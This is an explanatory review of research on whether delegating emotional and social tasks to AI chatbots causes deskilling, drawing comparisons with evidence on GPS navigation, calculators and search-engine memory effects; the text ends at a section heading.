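# Does delegating social and emotional work to AI erode human skills? What the evidence shows

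## What is predicted, and what would count as evidence for it?

Deskilling happens when having help with a task makes a person less able to do it alone. Researchers have long studied it in factories and cockpits. The question now also arises for social and emotional work, which includes understanding, comforting, persuading, apologising to and getting along with other people, and managing one's own feelings. Many people delegate some of this work to AI, letting it do all or part of a task they would otherwise have done themselves. Several philosophers and psychologists predict that people who do this will get worse at dealing with one another. Others expect no harm, or even an improvement.

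### Four ways to delegate a condolence letter

Suppose that Anna's colleague Tom has lost his father. Anna wants to write to him, finds it hard, and opens a chatbot.

She could confide in the chatbot late at night instead of ringing her sister, because Tom's loss has brought back her own mother's death. She could have it draft the letter from facts she supplies, then sign it. She could ask its advice on whether Tom wants company or wants to be left alone when he answers "Thanks, means a lot". Or she could use it as a coach, by writing the letter herself and asking which lines might hurt, or by rehearsing a phone call with the chatbot playing Tom.

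When Anna confides in the AI system, she doesn't have to calm herself or ask someone for help, and her sister gets no practice at comforting her. When the system writes the letter, Anna doesn't have to imagine what a grieving son would want to read, and when it interprets Tom's reply, she doesn't have to guess how he feels. With coaching, Anna still does the writing and the system only criticizes it, so coaching could add practice, unlike the other uses, which remove it.

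Real users do all of these. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found people who process their emotions with chatbots and people who rehearse difficult conversations with them. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), a review of the psychologist Sherry Turkle's book of the same name, mentions a man who asks his chatbot whether he is emotionally withholding.

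Asking AI for help with a task can also turn into seeking emotional support. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a worker who wants help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague, and someone who requests an apology text and reveals guilt about the fight behind it. They argue that emotional support from AI typically begins by accident like this, and that it happens mostly on general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude and less on companion chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support.

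### How common it is

Shi and colleagues report that about a quarter of users in a nationally representative US survey said they had turned to AI for emotional support, while about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude involve such support. Both figures can be true if many people do this occasionally. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. It counts writing, which would include Anna's letter, as a separate category, so the 1.9% largely misses people who have AI write their messages. The conversations date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and habits may have changed since.

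Figures for teenagers need more care. The website for Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* gives "over 70%" as the share of teens who rely on AI for companionship and emotional support. That number probably comes from a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media. According to All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions*, the survey found that 52% of teens used an AI companion regularly and 72% had used one, which doesn't mean that they relied on it. Sony AI cites another survey, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which 42% of high school students said that they or someone they know had used AI for companionship. Many of those students could have been thinking of the same user.

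People who feel dependent on AI chatbots may still use them mainly for purposes other than managing their feelings. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. When asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, these 74 gave a median answer of 2 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 for the rest.

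None of these surveys measured what share of their comforting, apologising and interpreting people now do through AI, which is the number that matters most for deskilling. Anna may write two condolence letters a year. If AI writes both, she gets no practice at writing them, but the two chats will barely change any count of what people use ChatGPT for.

### The skills at stake

Five abilities come up again and again in this debate, and psychologists have ways to test each of them.

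- Reading emotion is telling from a face, a voice or a message what someone feels. Test-takers look at photographs of eyes, or at short clips of actors, and choose the word that fits.
- Perspective-taking is working out what another person thinks, feels or wants. In one method researchers film a conversation, and a speaker then goes through the recording and writes down what he or she was thinking at certain moments. Other people watch the film and guess, and raters score how close they came.
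- Expressed empathy is how well a person's words make someone feel heard, as distinct from how much empathy the person feels. Participants reply to someone in distress, and either the recipient or a trained rater scores the reply.
- Repairing conflict covers apologising, compromising and cooling down a quarrel. Researchers film couples as they discuss a real disagreement and code what each partner does, or they score written apologies for elements such as admitting fault.
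- Managing one's own feelings is harder to observe. In laboratory studies people watch upsetting pictures and try to feel less upset, and researchers compare their ratings (sometimes also their heart rate or sweating) with those from pictures they simply watched. Many studies settle for a questionnaire.

A person can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a study that finds no effect on one may miss an effect on another. Anna's letter draws mostly on perspective-taking and expressed empathy. If her score on photographs of eyes stayed the same after a year of AI-written letters, that would be weak evidence that those two skills had not declined.

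### The prediction

The word deskilling comes from the study of labour. Shevlin's *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships* traces it to the political economist Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how employers broke complex jobs into simple ones to reduce workers' power. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014, in print 2015).

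Vallor argues that people become kind or fair much as they become good carpenters, by practising many times and seeing the results, so a technology that removes the opportunities for practice, or the feedback, leaves its users less able. Vallor's examples are automated weapons, new media habits and social robots. Care is the closest to Anna's case. Vallor's earlier *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) argues that looking after vulnerable people has moral value for the carer too, and that people should weigh this before handing the work to robots. Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, describes moral deskilling as a loss of skill at making moral decisions "due to lack of experience and practice".

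Vallor's 2014 paper treats decline as a danger rather than a certainty. Vallor also describes "rich but currently underrealized possibilities" for people to become more morally skilled through technology, but complains that market and cultural forces do not favour them. The paper was written long before ChatGPT, and other people have since applied its general argument about practice to chatbots.

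Turkle, who has studied people's bonds with machines at MIT for about forty years, applies the prediction directly to chatbots. The website for her new book, published in September 2026, warns of machines that teach people to "relinquish skills that make us human", including empathy and resilience. Her proposed mechanism is close to Vallor's. Turkle said in a 2023 Harvard Gazette article that chatbots deliver "pretend empathy" and that people's own capacity for empathy is at stake, because they nurture it by connecting with others. Much of the argument depends on the friction in real relationships. In Cooperman's account of the book, a chatbot soothes and affirms its user, while real friends warn, scold and have tiresome needs of their own. Someone who talks only to the chatbot never has to attend to those needs.

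Turkle's boldest claims are about the young. Some years ago, Turkle wrote in The New York Times that "children will lose the ability to have empathy" if they relate too consistently to objects that cannot form empathic ties. In the new book, Turkle says that generations who grow up with such a companion in their pocket "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". These are two predictions, since losing an ability is different from never developing it. The support that Cooperman relays is testimony from teachers, who describe pupils who cannot seem to put themselves in another child's place. The teachers may well be right about their pupils, but they have no way to separate the effects of chatbots from those of phones or the pandemic.

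*The impacts of companion AI on human relationships* (Malfacini, 2025) covers the benefits and design of companion chatbots as well as their risks. Shevlin gives perhaps the clearest account of why such systems might make people worse at dealing with humans. They could be a poor training environment. Someone who learns to socialise with an undemanding chatbot may be ill-prepared for people, just as a chess player who practises only against a basic chess computer will be ill-prepared for serious opponents. Users could also pick up bad habits, for instance from a customisable virtual girlfriend who rarely objects to anything.

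The chess comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, because strong players today benefit from training with strong computers. So the argument depends on chatbots staying undemanding, and companies could change how they build them.

Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe how particular features of companion chatbots, such as relationships with no natural end, might lead to harm. According to a summary from UT Austin, one possible harm is that users lose social skills or never develop them. Knox and colleagues call their causal claims speculative and untested. Shi and colleagues also predict that people who turn to AI for support will have "fewer opportunities to develop and practice" interpersonal skills.

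The prediction will come true only if AI replaces practice that people would otherwise have had, the skill depends on that practice, and dealing with AI doesn't provide equally good practice. Any of these could turn out false. If Anna would otherwise have bought a card with a printed verse, or sent nothing, the chatbot took no practice away from her. If she has written such letters for thirty years, her skill may survive a few years without practice.

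### The case for no loss, or a gain

Some writers think that delegation frees people for what matters more. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who hand tasks to a machine have more judgment left for difficult ones, and that attention to virtue and character could turn a loss of technical skill into a gain in humanistic skill. For example, Anna could let AI write the letter and use the time she saves to be with Tom.

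The argument is a reasonably good one for delegating spreadsheets, but it fits condolence letters badly because the humanistic part is what Anna hands over. The same paper also warns that people may always delegate one narrow skill first, and so lose it. Writing awkward personal messages seems a strong candidate for that skill.

The other hope is that AI teaches by example, since people have always learned to write letters by reading them. Perhaps Anna has never known what to write to the bereaved. The AI's draft mentions something kind Tom's father did and doesn't promise that time heals, and when a neighbour dies the following year, she writes something similar on her own. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* says that AI may build relational skill if people use it as a tool, or replace relationships if its benefits are too hard to get from humans. Pat Pataranutaporn of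 the MIT Media Lab likewise treats it as an open question whether long use of AI limits people's ability to express themselves or improves it.

Learning by example is most plausible when AI acts as a coach, because Anna still does the writing, and less plausible when she signs the AI's draft without paying it much attention.

### Atrophy, failure to acquire, and what can be mistaken for them

Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a shopping list, a device or an AI system, to reduce the mental work of a task. The term describes only what happens while the aid is in use, not what the person can do later. Deskilling is the further claim that the person's ability declines. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, treats deskilling as gradual and a matter of degree, which seems right, since nobody expects people who delegate their writing to forget how to write.

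Deskilling can happen in two ways. A skill can atrophy, meaning it weakens through lack of use, or a person can fail to acquire it because help was available when they would have learned it. If Anna and her fourteen-year-old son both have AI write their letters, Anna, who wrote her own for decades, risks atrophy, while her son, who has never written one, risks failing to acquire the skill.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for atrophy, which it considers the easier problem to spot and treat. A doctor who was once competent has earlier results to compare with, and the remedy is to resume the practice. Anna's son has no earlier results, so his trouble would show only in comparison with other boys who had written their own letters, and perhaps not for years. *Artefacts of Change*, on humanoid robots, raises the possibility that people who bond with a robot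 will likewise miss the chance to learn moral skills from human relationships.

A person may also keep a skill but stop wanting to use it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests that compromise and mutual care may come to feel less worthwhile next to a companion that is always accommodating. One woman in the study felt less like talking with her boyfriend, which she attributed to her conversations with the AI. Turkle makes a similar point in Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*: "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." This loss of willingness may be a more serious problem than a loss of skill, and could lead to atrophy if it lasted for years, but the woman may still be as good at talking with her boyfriend as she ever was.

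Finally, people do worse at first when a familiar tool is taken away, even if they still have the skill. Someone who has drafted every letter with AI for a year will be slow when she first writes without it, simply because her routine has changed. If she is back to normal by her third letter, she had lost very little skill. A single test on the day can't distinguish lost skill from a disrupted routine, and the same problem applies to drivers who get lost when their satellite navigation fails.

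### The standard of evidence

Deskilling would mean that people who delegated a task show a drop in unaided performance, which is how well they do the task without the tool. The drop would need to be measured against similar people who did not delegate, and still be there after a delay.

A trial could test for skill erosion by first asking 300 adults to write a condolence letter without help. They would then be randomly assigned either to use AI for every difficult message over the next six months or to write their own. A month after the AI is withdrawn, everyone would write to a different bereaved person, and readers who do not know which group each writer was in would rate how comforting the letters are.

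The comparison group is there because people change anyway. The coin toss is there because those who choose to delegate may already have been worse at writing, or lonelier. The month's delay gives people time to get over the surprise of working without the tool. It also guards against a false gain, since on the first day some participants will be repeating phrases they remember from the AI's drafts. People in the comparison group should do whatever they would have done without AI, including sending printed cards.

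Shevlin asks for something similar, data that follow people over time, perhaps with random assignment to use social AI or go without. A trial of whether social AI keeps people from acquiring skills in the first place would have to follow children for years, and few parents or ethics boards would agree to it. For that question, researchers may have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as between schools that introduced AI at different times.

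Most of the evidence people cite in this debate is of another kind, and much of it is self-report. Participants in the study by Milton and colleagues said they felt their abilities had atrophied. But those who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, so the two kinds of self-report disagreed, and neither tested what participants could still do. A sense of decline can also have causes other than lost skill. Someone who watches AI produce a graceful letter in seconds may think less of her own letters even if they are as good as before.

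Favourable self-reports are no better as evidence. Shevlin describes a 2023 survey in which 70 regular users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said it had been good for their social lives. But they had chosen the product and kept using it, and nobody observed them with other people.

Loneliness scores measure how much people feel they lack company, not how socially skilled they are. A widow who has just moved to a new town can score high and still be excellent with people. *Against frictionless AI* describes loneliness as a signal, like hunger, that gets people to ring a friend and work harder at managing their emotions around others. If that is right, a chatbot that relieves loneliness also removes a reason to practise these skills, so loneliness scores could fall while the skills weaken.

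Aided performance is how well people do while using the tool. *Against frictionless AI* also mentions a study in which recipients rated AI-generated empathic replies above human ones and felt more heard, although the ratings dropped once people knew the replies came from AI. So the letter Anna signs may be the best one Tom receives. But it reflects what she and the system can do together, and her own ability could be improving or declining in the meantime.

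Some studies meet part of the standard. In one that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers working with OpenAI assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, some about personal matters and others about non-personal topics. The study had a comparison group and ran for a reasonable length of time. But it measured whether participants would rather talk to a human or to an AI about personal issues, which is evidence about their willingness rather than their ability.

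## Has satellite navigation made people worse at finding their way?

People who expect AI to weaken human skills often point to satellite navigation. It became common in the 2000s, long enough ago for researchers to look for lasting effects. They usually call it GPS, after the Global Positioning System satellites it relies on.

GPS could harm navigation in two ways. Someone who follows a phone's directions through an unfamiliar town may learn less about that route and how places along it relate to each other. Years of relying on GPS might also make them slower to learn their way around a new city without it, which would be a much bigger loss. Experiments give some support to the first effect, but the evidence for the second is thin, and the largest studies have not found it.

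### How directions could replace a mental map

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two ways people can find their way without directions. One is to build a mental map of where landmarks lie in relation to each other. The other is to learn a series of turns, such as left at the bakery and then right at the bridge. The mental map depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also matters for remembering events, while the learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which matters for habits. Damage to either region impairs the method that depends on it but not the other.

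Memorized turns work well on a daily commute. If roadworks block a bridge on the route, those turns no longer help, but someone with a mental map can work out another way round.

Turn-by-turn directions give people ready-made responses. When Anna is told to turn right in 200 metres, she can do so without noticing the bakery or keeping track of where the station is. Dahmani and Bohbot propose that people who drive like this for years come to depend on responses even when the device is off, and get worse at building mental maps. They cite a brain-imaging study in which people who received directions while moving through a film simulation had less activity in the hippocampus than people who chose their own turns. That fits the proposed mechanism, but lower activity during one journey doesn't show a lasting change.

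### Learning less about one route

In *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system* (2008), Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used maps, and a third walked each route once with an experimenter and then again without help. At the end of a route, everyone estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape. According to Dahmani and Bohbot, the GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group that had first walked with an experimenter.

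That comparison is a little unfair, since the third group had seen each route before. The GPS group also walked farther and stopped more often than the other two, which suggests that the device itself was hard to use. According to a British Psychological Society digest, the researchers' explanations were that people were not used to the technology, that the small screen could not always show their position and destination together, and that they stared down at it instead of looking around. Phones have since fixed some of these problems. Ishikawa compared GPS with a paper map again in 2019 and found no difference in how well people estimated directions.

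Other experiments suggest that how much people learn about a place depends on whether they have to plan their route. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, people whose device displayed a route simply followed it, and they recognised fewer scenes afterwards than people with a paper map that showed no route. Münzer and colleagues (2012) found that people who followed route directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout of the place.

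*GPS use and navigation ability*, a systematic review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), found six experiments that compared how well GPS users and other people knew an environment. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. The two favourable results are weaker than they look, because one research team let people keep the GPS during the test, and the other found an advantage only in the number of paths people drew. On balance, it seems likely that Anna would know the town better if she had planned her own way through it, but it is hard to say how much better from so few experiments.

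### Fifty drivers in Montreal

The best-known evidence for a lasting loss of navigation skill comes from Dahmani and Bohbot's study of 50 drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, who drove at least four days a week. Interviewers estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers also filled in questionnaires about how often they relied on GPS, how dependent on it they felt, and how good they thought their sense of direction was.

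The drivers then explored two virtual mazes, each with paths leading out from a central platform and landmarks such as mountains and trees in the background. One maze had twelve paths in six pairs, with an object at the end of one path in each pair. Once a driver had learned which paths to take, the researchers paired them differently, so that a path once on the left might now be on the right. This would mislead a driver who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids", but not one who had learned that the path lay just to the right of the pyramids. In the other maze, drivers collected objects from four of eight paths and then had to find the objects in the remaining four. Afterwards they drew the maze and explained how they had solved it.

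Drivers who had spent more hours using GPS did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs (r = −.22). They also drew poorer maps (−.22), noticed fewer landmarks (−.26) and used a mental map less (−.20). These correlations (r) are weak, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

Many other correlations were close to zero. Hours of GPS use had no clear relation to how quickly drivers learned either maze, or to how many mistakes they made while learning the second. At the end of the second maze, the researchers hid the landmarks behind a wall, which should confuse people who navigate by them. If heavy GPS users rely less on landmarks, they should have made fewer errors here than the other drivers, but they didn't (r = .04). The researchers compared three measures of GPS habits with eleven maze scores, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant, while chance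 alone would produce about two. However, several of the scores overlap, so the nine results are not independent.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers came back for a second session. The researchers had not planned one, and by then many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more on the second trial with new pairs (r = −.68) and in map drawing (r = −.52). These correlations are large, and following the same people over time gives better evidence than testing them once.

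Thirteen people are still too few to support a causal claim. In a group that size, one or two unusual drivers can create a large correlation or hide one. The 95% interval for the −.68 correlation (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −.91 to −.10, so the true relation could be very strong or almost negligible. On the first trial with new pairs, which tests much the same skill, the correlation was .05, with an interval from −.60 to .60. The drivers also weren't assigned to use more or less GPS, and someone who lost interest in exploring might both use GPS more and pay less attention to landmarks.

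Dahmani and Bohbot still think it likely that GPS caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators had been turning to GPS, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, which they didn't (r = .07). But this assumes that people can judge their own sense of direction, and these drivers didn't seem able to. Their self-ratings had no relation to their scores in the second maze. In the first, drivers who rated their sense of direction highly learned faster but then made more errors with the new pairs. So it is quite possible that the weaker navigators used GPS more from the start. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from their retest and call for a larger replication.

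### What the pooled studies show

Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and were able to pool the results of 18.

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment (for example, drawing a map of it) | −.18 | −.28 to −.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −.25 | −.39 to −.12 |
| Wayfinding (for example, reaching a place by a short route) | .07 | −.28 to .41 |

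A correlation of −.18 means that GPS use accounts for about 3% of the differences between people in how well they know an environment, and a correlation of −.25 means about 6%. If 100 people used GPS more than average and 100 used it less, a correlation of −.18 would put about 56 of the heavy users in the bottom half for environmental knowledge, compared with 44 of the light users. A person's map drawing would therefore be a poor guide to how much they used GPS.

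The figure for environmental knowledge also combines the two effects that Anna's trip illustrates. Some of the studies tested people on a place they had just crossed with GPS. Others asked people about their everyday GPS use, then tested them somewhere new without GPS. The figure for sense of direction is based on how people judge their own ability.

The wayfinding result has little bearing on lost skill, because in eight of the review's nine wayfinding experiments people had the GPS with them during the test. Those experiments measured aided performance, and Miola and colleagues say that evidence on wayfinding without GPS is lacking. The result is also imprecise, since its interval includes both a moderate harm and a larger benefit.

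The reviewers judged 69% of the studies to be at moderate or high risk of bias. Almost none of the experimenters reported whether their navigation tests were reliable, and none reported keeping participants or staff unaware of who was in which group. Only seven of the eleven experiments clearly assigned people at random.

### Tests of general ability

One experiment in the review did test people before and after three months of GPS use. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, gave 17 volunteers glasses with a built-in GPS display and asked them to navigate with the glasses for at least three hours a week. Another 16 people walked without GPS. Both groups then returned to a virtual city, where they had to find places and point towards them with no map on the screen. The glasses group had not declined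 relative to the others on either task.

This is the right kind of experiment, but a weak one. The researchers did not assign people at random, but put those more willing to wear the glasses in the GPS group and those less willing, such as people who already wore spectacles, in the other. The glasses crashed, slipped and hurt, and according to the device logs, volunteers wore them on the move with GPS running for an average of only about 15 hours over the three months. That is very little for people who were mostly in their twenties or thirties and had been finding their way around since childhood. With groups this small, the researchers would also probably have missed anything but a large effect. The experiment is evidence against a rapid loss of ability, but it does not rule out a slow one.

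Fajnerová and colleagues also scanned the volunteers' brains. Studies of London taxi drivers had suggested that constant navigation can enlarge the hippocampus, and the team suspected that GPS might do the reverse. Some connections between the hippocampus and other regions weakened slightly in the glasses group and strengthened in the other group. But none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of connections tested, and the two groups' scans already differed at the start. The researchers call the result preliminary.

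A much larger study found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation ability. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 817 Americans with an average age of 26 on Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game. Players study a map, close it, and steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. Earlier work showed that scores on the game predict how well people find their way in real streets. The researchers measured reliance on GPS with six of the seven questions that Dahmani and Bohbot used. Players who relied on it more took routes about as short as everyone else's (the coefficient was −.02, with an interval from −.07 to .03). The relation differed a little between men and women, but this explained less than 1% of the variation in scores.

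The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. The Montreal drivers had to learn a place by looking around, while the game's players had to remember a map. Yavuz told Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, that the game study's finding applies at least to navigating new places with a map. GPS might still affect how much people notice of their surroundings. The game study also had few non-users. Its players' average reliance score was about 3.5 out of 5, so it mostly compared moderate users with heavy ones.

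### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

Even where GPS use and poor navigation are correlated, poor navigation may be the cause, because people who get lost easily have good reason to use GPS.

For *How is GPS used?* (2024), Topete, He and colleagues surveyed 249 people, most of them students, and measured how much they used GPS separately from how much they felt they needed it. Those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (r = −.56) and felt more anxious about finding their way (r = .43). The researchers also gave 61 of them an objective test, which involved learning the layout of a virtual campus, then pointing to its buildings and placing them on a map. Those who felt more dependent did worse (r = −.34). The correlation between test scores and actual use of turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −.23).

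If following directions weakened the skill, how much people followed directions should predict poor scores at least as well as how dependent they felt. With only 61 people, though, the gap between −.34 and −.23 could easily be chance. Topete and colleagues say that they cannot tell cause from effect, and that each may contribute to the other, with unsure navigators using GPS, getting less practice and becoming less sure. They also found that people used GPS less in places they knew, and used it most for traffic and arrival times, which a mental map cannot provide.

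A study of older drivers more clearly links GPS use to low confidence. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, tested 895 people aged 65 and over, more than 80% of whom used GPS. Those who used it more often rated their own ability to find their way lower, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. These drivers seem to use GPS because they doubt their ability, more than because they lack it.

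GPS may help some people with a poor sense of direction keep driving. Among drivers who scored poorly on one of the orientation tests, those with GPS drove about 6,400 miles a year and those without it about 5,000. Perhaps people who drive more are more likely to buy GPS. But if having GPS does make nervous drivers more willing to go out, they get some experience of new places they would otherwise have missed, even if they learn less on each trip.

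Ishikawa's 2019 study, as Topete and colleagues describe it, found that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, even after allowing for their sense of direction and other spatial abilities. That adjustment makes the result harder to explain by poor navigators choosing GPS, although the navigation test had only three trials. By contrast, *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 200 people who sketched a virtual city after learning it from a video, those who used GPS more for finding their way drew better maps.

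Research since then has not settled the matter. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, March 2026) still described concerns about long-term harm from offloading in general as "mainly speculative". Better measures are being developed. *Spatial Cognition in the Field* tested orientation in ordinary life, rather than just once in a laboratory, by having people point their phones north several times a day for two weeks.

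The largest gap in the evidence is about people who have had GPS since before they could drive. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that their older drivers may have formed their spatial abilities before GPS was common. If so, the study is evidence about whether people lose skills they already have, not whether they fail to develop them. Topete and colleagues think starting to use GPS young could do more harm. Studies like Yavuz and colleagues' might not detect this, because they compare young people with one another. If nearly all of them had failed to develop the same skill, the heavy GPS users would look no worse than the rest.

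## Have calculators and search engines weakened arithmetic and memory?

Few researchers have studied navigation in people who had GPS before they learned to find their way, but more have studied arithmetic in children who had calculators while they were learning it. Calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, and researchers soon began comparing children who learned mathematics with them to children who learned without them. Most of the children who used calculators could do sums on paper at least as well as the others. The exceptions were mainly younger children and those who hadn't yet learned to multiply.

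The evidence on memory is less clear. People often remember less of what they expect a computer to store for them. But the experiments behind this finding tested memory for particular facts, and didn't test whether years of looking things up make people worse at remembering in general.

### Lessons with calculators, tests without

Deskilling has to be measured on tests taken without calculators, because children can be expected to score higher when they have one. Two American meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, separated tests taken with calculators from tests taken without them. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 reports from 1969 to 1982. People usually cite the 1986 journal version, by Hembree and Donald Dessart. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, pooled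 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, and a journal version followed in 2003. The table compares students who used calculators in ordinary mathematics lessons with students who did not.

| | Hembree | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Average students, no calculator in the test | Better at arithmetic and problem solving, except in Grade 4, where arithmetic was worse | Arithmetic the same up to Grade 8 and better in high school; problem solving better |
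| Low-ability students, no calculator in the test | No difference | Better at both |
| High-ability students, no calculator in the test | No difference | Arithmetic the same; problem solving better |
| Calculator allowed in the test | Low-ability and average students better at both; high-ability students better at problem solving only | All students better at both |

The table shows harm only in Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. Perhaps many children at that age are still learning to multiply and divide long numbers on paper, and a calculator lets them skip the practice. The harm could also be a fluke, since splitting results by grade, ability and type of test will probably produce an odd one somewhere. Ellington's newer studies showed no harm to average students' arithmetic between kindergarten and Grade 8, but they don't settle the question because a loss in one grade might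 not show up in an average over nine.

Where the table shows no difference, calculators may still have had an effect too small for the studies to detect. But a large loss of skill would probably have shown up in Hembree's 79 reports. Most of them were doctoral dissertations, so journals are less likely to have filtered out unwelcome results.

These findings are probably consistent with the idea that skills depend on practice. The children used calculators alongside traditional lessons, so they still did plenty of sums by hand. Calculators may also have improved that practice, for instance by letting them check answers immediately. A class that did all its arithmetic by calculator from the first day might have done much worse.

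### Which children lose out

Education Week (2008) describes a study of elementary schools by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz. Using a calculator made no difference to the performance of pupils with a solid understanding of multiplication, but it had a negative effect on pupils who struggled with it. This is consistent with the idea that children may learn multiplication facts by working them out, so a child who already knows that seven eights are 56 loses little by using a calculator.

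This may not conflict with Ellington's finding that low-ability students gained from calculators, because the two studies sorted children differently. A weak sixteen-year-old may have known for years the times tables that a bright eight-year-old hasn't learned yet. How far a child has got with a skill seems more useful than overall ability for predicting who will fail to acquire it.

British advice to teachers also depends on age. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on teaching mathematics to children aged nine to fourteen in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, written for the Education Endowment Foundation, an education research charity. They drew on 66 meta-analyses of more than 3,000 studies, though only a fraction of these concerned calculators. They conclude that calculators can be "very effective for developing non-calculator computation skills" when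 teachers combine them with mental and other methods (quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*). Children taught this way are also likely to use calculators less often and more effectively. The reviewers advise against daily use in primary school but favour frequent, unrestricted access in secondary school.

They rate the strength of this evidence as high. However, it is not fully independent of the American work, because they worked mainly from existing meta-analyses and so probably counted many of the same classrooms again.

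### Adults who learned by hand

This research followed schoolchildren who were still learning, so it is evidence about whether people fail to acquire a skill, not whether they lose it over decades. An accountant who learned long division in 1975 and has used a machine ever since may well have become slower at it, but these studies can't confirm that.

Even for children, the results cover a short period. Ellington looked for studies of whether students kept their skills after the lessons ended, but found too few for a statistically significant result. She had too little data to analyse whether the skills carried over to other kinds of problem. Hembree's reports also contain little about children before Grade 3, when they learn to add and subtract. Few people carried a calculator at the time of those reports, so the children probably still got some arithmetic practice in shops and at home.

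The gap for adults would be hard to fill now because nearly everyone has a calculator on their phone, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers could give today's forty-year-olds the sums that forty-year-olds did in 1970, but schools have changed what they teach since then, so a lower score might only mean that people had spent less time on long division as children.

A calculator also leaves much of the thinking to its user. Someone who has to take 140 pupils to a museum in 30-seat coaches must work out that they need to divide, and that an answer of 4.67 means booking five coaches. An AI assistant can do all of this, as it did with the fraction problems in some recent experiments, so the fairly good record of calculators may not carry over to AI.

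### The Google effect

The claim that search engines weaken memory owes much to one short paper. In *Google effects on memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported four experiments and concluded that people treat the internet as an outside memory, much as one spouse relies on the other to remember birthdays. Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results, which depend heavily on which of the four experiments was repeated.

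The first experiment tested what trivia questions make people think of, rather than their memory for facts. Students answered easy or hard questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. Then, while remembering a six-digit number, they pressed a key to identify the colour of words shown in red or blue. People tend to do this more slowly when a word is already on their mind, because its meaning distracts them. The students were slower with computer words such as "Google" than with other words such as "Target", particularly after hard questions. Sparrow and colleagues inferred that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

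This word-interference effect is the one that failed to replicate. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including this one. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a replication database, the p-value was .26 after the first round of testing and .45 for both rounds combined. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant only if the p-value is below .05. The combined rounds included 234 people, several times as many as the original study.

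Sparrow objected that the replication differed from the original in ways that mattered. Participants had seen the same words several times, they had memorised one number for a whole block of words instead of a new one for each word, and the computer terms dated from 2006. Camerer's team had asked for the original materials but not received them.

A group in Berlin then repeated the experiment with these points in mind and reported it in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020). They chose current words such as "WhatsApp", showed each word once and set a new number every time. They tested 117 people and analysed the 89 closest in age to the original students. After hard questions, these people took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words, so the predicted delay did not appear. The data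 were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. The colour test showed no sign of reliance on the internet, although 57 of the 78 people who answered a question about their habits said they would normally look up a hard question online.

The Berlin group also found problems in the original paper, which gives the number of students as 46 in one place but reports statistics that imply about 69. The main result rests on four of 24 words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike), and the paper doesn't explain why the researchers picked those four. With so few responses from each person, a difference could easily appear by chance. It seems best to disregard the first experiment.

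### Remembering what the computer will delete

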